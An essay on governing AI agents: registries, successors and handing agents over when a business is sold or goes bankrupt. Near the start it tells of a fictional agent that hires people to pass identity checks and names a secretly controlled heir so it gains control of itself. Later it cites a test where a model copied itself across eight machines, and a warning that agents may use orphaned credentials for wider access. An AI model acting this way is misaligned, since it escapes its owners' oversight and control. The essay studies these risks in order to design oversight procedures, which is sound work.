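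Hu and Fangting wrote a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, to explore what might be done. It requires every agent on the blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. Once the owner's death is proven, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir doesn't claim it, verified humans vote on a new steward. If too few vote, the agent passes into common ownership.

They then looked for ways to defeat their own rules. Thieves could register a false death and inherit the agents of someone who was still alive. Stricter identity checks would make this harder, but would also make a fake verified identity more valuable. In the final stage, an agent hires people to pass the identity checks and names an heir that it secretly controls, so it gains control of itself when its real owner dies. All the documents are in order, but an invented witness reports being unable to arrange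 a meeting with the owner.

The story is speculation, but companies that exist only on paper are an ordinary problem in company law. A shell company can have a valid registration number and a director who lends their name to hundreds of other companies. An agent registry that checked only the documents would accept it as the company responsible for an agent. The registry should also require a responsible person to confirm that they know what the agent does and can stop it. For the riskiest agents, they should confirm this in a live conversation.

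Naming a successor is a good idea for companies too. When the retailer registers the purchasing agent, it could name its parent company, with the parent's written consent. If the retailer dissolved, the registry could contact the parent, which would already have agreed to take over the agent or shut it down. The successor should not be another subsidiary that is likely to fail at the same time.

### Objections to registration

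The most obvious objection is cost. At $50 a year for each registration, a company with 5,000 agents would pay $250,000, even if most of them only summarised meetings. Setting up a separate company for each agent would cost much more, because each company would need accounts and tax returns. The sensible response is to register only agents that can spend money, make contracts or change other people's records. AULA also makes it easier to register agents that copy themselves, because each copy gets an entry beneath the agent that created it and can never have wider powers than that agent. Checking every act through the interlock adds delay, but Blycha and colleagues have not yet measured how much.

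Companies may also object that a public registry would reveal their plans. A competitor could learn, for example, that the retailer had just registered ten agents to buy furniture. AULA's public record therefore contains no names, prices or contract terms. People can search it by agent but not by company, and the registrar keeps the owner's identity separately. A supplier learns who owns an agent from the credential the agent presents.

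That protects business secrets but makes it harder for people who never dealt with the agent to find out who owns it. The customer who burned her hands on drain cleaner would not have seen the agent's credential. Even if she found its registration number, she would have to ask the registrar for the owner's name, and the registrar would disclose it only as the law allowed. Individuals who run agents at home have a good claim to this privacy, but companies have a weaker one because their names are already in a public register. A fair compromise would let anyone with an agent's number see which company is responsible for it, but not search for all of a company's agents.

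A more serious objection is that the worst agents will never be registered. Blycha and colleagues cite a simplified test by Anthropic in which an openly available model copied itself to every machine in an eight-machine network in four of five trials. No registry could have prevented that. They answer that registered companies should refuse to deal with unregistered agents, which would then struggle to buy computing power or sell their work. They concede that the benefit grows with the share of agents registered, and that someone with enough means and motive can stay outside the system. Arbel and colleagues argue that voluntary adoption of A-corps will not be enough and that the law will have to require it.

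The objection has less force for orphaned agents than for criminal ones. The purchasing agent openly uses a normal bank and supplier portal, and if both refused expired credentials, most of its orders would stop. It could still email a supplier that never checks, but that supplier would risk not being paid. A few banks and large trading platforms could therefore stop many such orders before any country had a complete registry.

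Agreeing on who should run the registry is harder. A vendor that certifies its own agents has a conflict of interest. Blycha and colleagues want an operator that is independent of AI vendors and deployers and owes duties to a court or regulator. They leave open whether it must also be independent of the services that keep the full legal records. Governments could run the registry or approve a private one. Nooriam, the company that developed AULA's protocols, currently maintains them, but Blycha and colleagues suggest that a standards body could take over.

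According to Blycha and colleagues, Estonia is testing identity codes for AI agents, Singapore is exploring whether the internet's domain name system could track them, and a draft law in Vietnam would link software's electronic identity to its owner. None of the national digital identity systems they surveyed yet lets an outsider check whether an agent is acting within the authority its owner gave it. If each country builds a separate registry, a German supplier will need a way to trust an entry made in Singapore.

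The registry's operator could be sold or go bankrupt. As Blycha and colleagues acknowledge, whether the rights recorded in AULA's registry would survive depends on the registry's terms, any law behind it and how well the operator is protected from insolvency. The LEI system handles this better because GLEIF can move a failing issuer's codes to another issuer, and companies keep the same code. An agent registry should have a similar arrangement before it accepts its first registration, including a second operator that holds a current copy of the records.

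## A handover procedure for agents

A company that sells its business could hand over its AI agents much as a British bank hands over a senior manager's job. The procedure proposed here combines established practices, such as handover notes and cancelling tokens at the service that issued them, with newer ideas such as short-lived credentials. Nobody has tested it as a whole. It is mainly for asset sales, which strain all four links between an agent and the people behind it, but most of the steps would also suit a merger or a reorganisation.

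### What current guidance asks for

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), published by Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, contains some of the most detailed official advice on agents. It recommends that every agent have its own identity, tied to a human user, a department or a supervising agent, and that a company track all these identities in one central system. An agent's authority should be narrow, limited in time and non-transferable. Under that last principle, the competitor that buys the retailer's shops could not inherit the purchasing agent's authority and would have to grant its own.

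The framework has no procedure for the sale or closure of the company itself. Assigning an agent to a department is also risky because the department may close, and a supervising agent cannot be held accountable. Better advice comes from Brodie, a partner at the law firm Gowling WLG, who says that every agent should have a named business owner and that ownership should not rest solely with IT.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked the public whether agents' identities should follow organisational boundaries, and how companies should issue and revoke agents' keys. It drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* argued that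 each agent needs its own credentials, bound to whoever operates the agent. It also warned that an agent may use orphaned credentials it finds to gain wider access.

In September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, but its project on agents was still collecting comments in November, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The project will at first cover only agents inside a company's own systems, so it won't yet address whether a supplier should trust an order from another company's agent.

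### Before the deal

The seller should start its inventory with credentials, because an agent without them can do little harm. The seller asks its bank for every key that can make payments, and its email provider, supplier portals and cloud services for every connected application. It then checks what each credential did over the past 13 months, long enough to catch an annual job. Company card statements can reveal subscriptions that staff have forgotten. Staff can explain the activity found and may know of agents the search missed.

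The search is least reliable for agents that use an employee's own login, which NIST describes as a common pattern. Their actions are logged under the employee's name, and only odd details, such as orders placed at three every morning, suggest that software placed them. If the buyer and seller compete, competition law may prevent the buyer from seeing supplier prices before closing. In that case, an outside firm can check the inventory and tell the buyer only which agents exist and what they can do.

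For each agent, the inventory should list the company and the person responsible for it, its purpose, and an expiry date. An agent that can spend money or make contracts also needs a list of its credentials and who can cancel each one, a list of its unpaid orders, and a handover note that includes the departing manager's opinions.

The agent loses its access on the expiry date unless the responsible person renews it. The date has to be set on the credentials themselves, because recording it in a spreadsheet doesn't cut off access. IMDA describes a strict version at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly payroll run, the human resources director issues the payroll agent an authorisation that lists the employee records it may use and caps the total it may pay out. Secure hardware checks every action against those limits. Presumably the agent cannot pay anyone the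 following month unless the director authorises it again.

A 90-day expiry period would be reasonable for the purchasing agent in ordinary times, but if the agent were forgotten just after a renewal, it could still order about $640,000 of goods. Once a sale is agreed, the seller should therefore bring every expiry date forward to two weeks after closing, which cuts that figure to $100,000. This should include credentials the seller cannot match to any agent, because those are the most likely to belong to a forgotten one.

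### In the agreement

The sale contract should include a schedule that lists each agent and states whether it will be transferred, shut down or kept by the seller. Lawyers already write similar terms when the buyer wants the AI itself. The law firm Reed Smith recommends that the seller disclose any known odd behaviour by its AI systems and let the buyer test them before closing. The seller should also pay for harm that the AI caused before the sale. Three lawyers at Quarles & Brady argue in Bloomberg Government's *AI's Risks to M&A Deals Require Early Planning and Model Testing* (2026) that compensation may not be enough, because a dispute over training data could force the buyer to destroy the model it paid for. They report that buyers are negotiating a right to abandon the deal if the seller cannot document where a model came from.

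A retailer that rents its agent does not control the model's training data, but it can make the same kinds of promise about the agent. It would warrant that it had carried out the agreed search, listed in the schedule every agent it found, and disclosed every occasion it knew of when an agent exceeded its instructions. The buyer may also want a promise that no other agents exist. Even a careful seller cannot be sure of that, but the promise would settle who pays if another agent is found later.

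An indemnity, or promise to cover the buyer's losses, is worth little if the seller is about to dissolve. Part of the price should therefore stay in escrow until the deadline for claims has passed. Reed Smith suggests 18 to 24 months for AI risks.

The contract also needs a default rule for agents that either company finds later:

1. Whoever finds the agent suspends it that day and tells the other company.
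2. The seller bears the losses from everything the agent did before the buyer learned of it, minus the value of any goods the buyer keeps.
3. If the buyer does not accept the agent in writing within ten working days, the seller cancels its credentials.

This rule puts the early losses on the seller because the seller had the best chance of finding the agent. It binds only the two companies, so a supplier can still sue whichever one owes it money. The seller also has to keep someone who can cancel credentials, because its bank will not take instructions from the buyer.

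### On closing day

The order of the steps matters, because an agent with two sets of working credentials might order everything twice.

1. The buyer's responsible person suspends the agent herself, with the seller's staff present.
2. The seller cancels the old credentials at the services that issued them, and somebody tries each one to confirm that it fails.
3. The responsible person signs an acceptance that states what the agent does, how much it can spend and how to stop it.
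4. The buyer obtains new credentials in its own name, with a lower spending limit and an early expiry date.
5. Both companies tell the suppliers, the bank and the vendor which company the agent now acts for.
6. The responsible person restarts the agent.

Suspending the agent also tests whether the buyer can stop it. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that an unused and untested power to stop a system "is a claim, not a fact". New credentials are necessary even if the buyer trusts the seller, because a vendor or former contractor may still have copies of the old ones. The bank should enforce the lower spending limit.

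### After closing

Any agent that nobody has accepted should stop when its credentials expire, if not before. The seller should give its records to a custodian that will outlast it, such as a law firm, and pay for the storage in advance. The buyer can have a copy, but it should not hold the only one, since a claimant may want to sue the buyer.

The file should contain the agent's instructions, order logs, approvals, model changes and handover note, and the sale schedule and the seller's insurance policies, but no working credentials. The seller should name the custodian in its notice of dissolution, and the storage contract should let anyone with a plausible claim see the relevant entries, but not other people's personal data or prices. The seller should pay for at least three years of storage, to match Delaware's usual limit for suing a dissolved company, or ten if EU product liability rules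 apply.

Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish answerability, which a record can provide, from accountability, which requires that an explanation can lead to a correction or a penalty. For an injured customer or an unpaid supplier, that usually means payment, and a dissolved seller can pay only from the escrow and its insurance.

### Insurance

If the agent bought drain cleaner before the retailer closed and a customer burned her hands with it afterwards, the retailer's general liability policy would probably not pay, because the injury happened after the policy ended. Professional and technology policies usually cover only claims made during the policy period. If the agent leaked a supplier's confidential prices in March, the retailer's policy ended in June and the supplier found out in September, the supplier would have a valid claim that no insurer would cover.

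Tail cover fills part of this gap by extending the time for claims about earlier acts, often to six years after a sale. The seller has to arrange it before the policy ends. It generally excludes anything that happens after the closing date, so it would not cover orders an orphaned agent placed after that date.

Some insurers are also excluding AI from their policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies, which applies to almost any use of AI. A buyer should check its own policies and those of the company it is buying for such clauses before relying on them.

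Buyers can also insure against false warranties by the seller. Reed Smith expects these policies to exclude known problems and certain regulatory risks, and advises adjusting the escrow and indemnities to account for those exclusions. If the retailer discloses that its agent once ordered far too many coats, the insurer will probably exclude losses of that kind, and the buyer should ask for a larger escrow or a lower price.

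None of this insurance normally pays a company's ordinary bills. The coat suppliers would need to buy their own trade credit insurance, which pays when a customer cannot. Injured people are better placed, because many American states require liability insurers to pay valid claims even if the insured company is bankrupt. Claimants still have to find out who the insurer was, so the custodian needs copies of the policies.

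### An asset sale, with dates

Suppose the retailer sells its shops, stock and brand to the competitor in 2027.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | The retailer asks its bank and other services for lists of working credentials |
| 14 January | The bank lists a payment key that no department has reported, and finance traces it to the purchasing agent |
| 1 February | The purchasing manager, who is taking redundancy, writes her handover note |
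| 1 March | The companies sign the contract, and the competitor names its head of buying as the responsible person |
| 31 March | The sale closes, and the agent restarts with new credentials, a limit of $10,000 a week and an expiry date of 30 April |
| 30 April | After checking a month of orders, the head of buying restores the $50,000 limit and renews the credentials until 29 July |
| 12 May | The competitor discovers a second agent, which emails discount codes to customers |
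| 26 May | Nobody has accepted the second agent, so the retailer cancels its credentials |
| 30 June | The retailer has paid its last supplier invoices, which fell due the day before, and files to dissolve |
| 30 September 2028 | The escrow ends after 18 months |

Department heads had not reported the purchasing agent because they thought of it as an IT system. The handover note records why the agent never buys the cheapest pyjamas and states that it mistakes promotional sales for lasting demand. If it does so again in April, the new limit allows it to order $40,000 of unwanted coats in four weeks, down from $200,000 under the old limit.

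The suppliers benefit most from the retailer's decision to wait until the end of June. The last invoices from before the sale fall due on 29 June, after the usual 90 days, and the retailer still has the sale price to pay them with. The inventory ensures that the directors know about these debts before they dissolve the company.

The search missed the discount agent because the agent used a marketing employee's login. The competitor learned of the agent only when customers arrived with codes that none of its staff had issued. Under the default rule, the retailer bears the cost of the discounts up to 12 May, and the competitor recovers that amount from the escrow.

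### A bankruptcy with nobody left to sign

Now suppose the retailer never finds a buyer. On Friday 5 November 2027 it files for liquidation under Chapter 7 of the US Bankruptcy Code. The directors resign and the staff stop work. On the following Tuesday, a trustee who has never heard of the purchasing agent takes over to sell the remaining assets and repay the creditors.

The procedure can still work if the retailer set it up beforehand, because stopping an agent doesn't require a signature and keeping it running does. The purchasing manager last renewed the agent's credentials on 1 September, and they expire on 30 November. Without another safeguard, the agent could place orders totalling $200,000 over the four weeks that begin in November after the filing.

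An agent that spends money should therefore also need weekly confirmation to keep running. IMDA recommends denying an agent's actions by default when its human supervisors are unreachable. If the purchasing manager or her deputy has to confirm the agent by noon every Monday, it stops on 8 November because neither of them is there. This rule applies whether or not the retailer is solvent, so it should avoid the legal doubts about contract terms triggered by a bankruptcy filing.

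The stop has to block orders as well as payments. A bank that hears of the filing will probably freeze the retailer's account, but the agent's login to the suppliers' portal would still work. The agent would keep ordering goods that nobody could pay for, which is worse for the suppliers than if it could still pay.

The retailer's accountant holds a copy of the inventory, which the retailer updated every quarter, and sends it to the trustee on 10 November. The trustee cancels all four credentials and uses the order log to identify the suppliers, who need notice of the bankruptcy. American sales law generally lets suppliers stop goods still on the way to an insolvent buyer. They may never recover most of what the retailer already owed them, and the procedure can only prevent that debt from growing.

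If the trustee later sells the brand and stock, the buyer should set up a new agent, because nobody can explain the old one.

### Objections

Stopping an agent can do more harm than letting it run. If Terminal 3's payroll agent stopped, employees might not be paid, and an agent that adjusts patients' medication could not safely stop without a replacement. The inventory should record what will happen if such an agent loses its responsible person. For the purchasing agent, a two-week grace period for basic stock would be enough. IMDA warns that staff who rely on agents may forget how to do the work themselves, so they need to practise while the agent is still running.

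For the few agents that must not stop, the companies should make a signed acceptance a condition of closing, as the Quarles & Brady lawyers recommend for licence and compliance checks. This does not help in a bankruptcy, where there is no closing date to force a decision. A hospital would then need another organisation that had already agreed to take over the agent.

Approval can also become a formality. A head of buying who has to accept 200 agents on closing day is likely to sign the forms without checking each agent. NIST describes the same problem with agents that ask for permission so often that people learn to click "allow" without thinking. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean that reviewers are not checking carefully, or that the agent is performing well.

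A company can test whether the new responsible person is ready to sign by mixing a few deliberately bad orders into the sample she reviews. If she approves an order for 5,000 winter coats in May, she is not ready. She will have time for this review only if few agents need individual acceptance. Dayos, a software company described in IMDA's framework, sorts the work of its IT support agent in a similar way. The agent handles the 60 per cent of requests that are minor and reversible, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. An engineer must approve its actions on another 30 per cent, and it may not handle the remaining 10 per cent.

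The full procedure would be too expensive for many small firms. A shop with three agents does not need an escrow or a clean set of warranties. Its owner can get most of the benefit in an afternoon by checking the bank's list of payment keys, the email account's connected applications and the last year of card statements. A one-page record for each agent, with a copy at the accountant's office, would be enough. Vendors could make this easier by asking every customer to name a responsible person and set an expiry date before an agent can spend money.

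The hardest objection to answer is that a buyer could name a subsidiary with little money, such as ShopBuyer, as the responsible company. The acceptance should therefore state how much the agent could owe at any one time and show that the company can pay it. The purchasing agent could owe about $640,000, so a subsidiary with $50,000 would need a bond or a guarantee from its parent.

Suppliers can insist on insurance or enough capital by refusing credit to a company that offers neither. The customer who burned her hands could not demand anything, so protecting people like her would take a law that requires one or the other from any company that runs such an agent.
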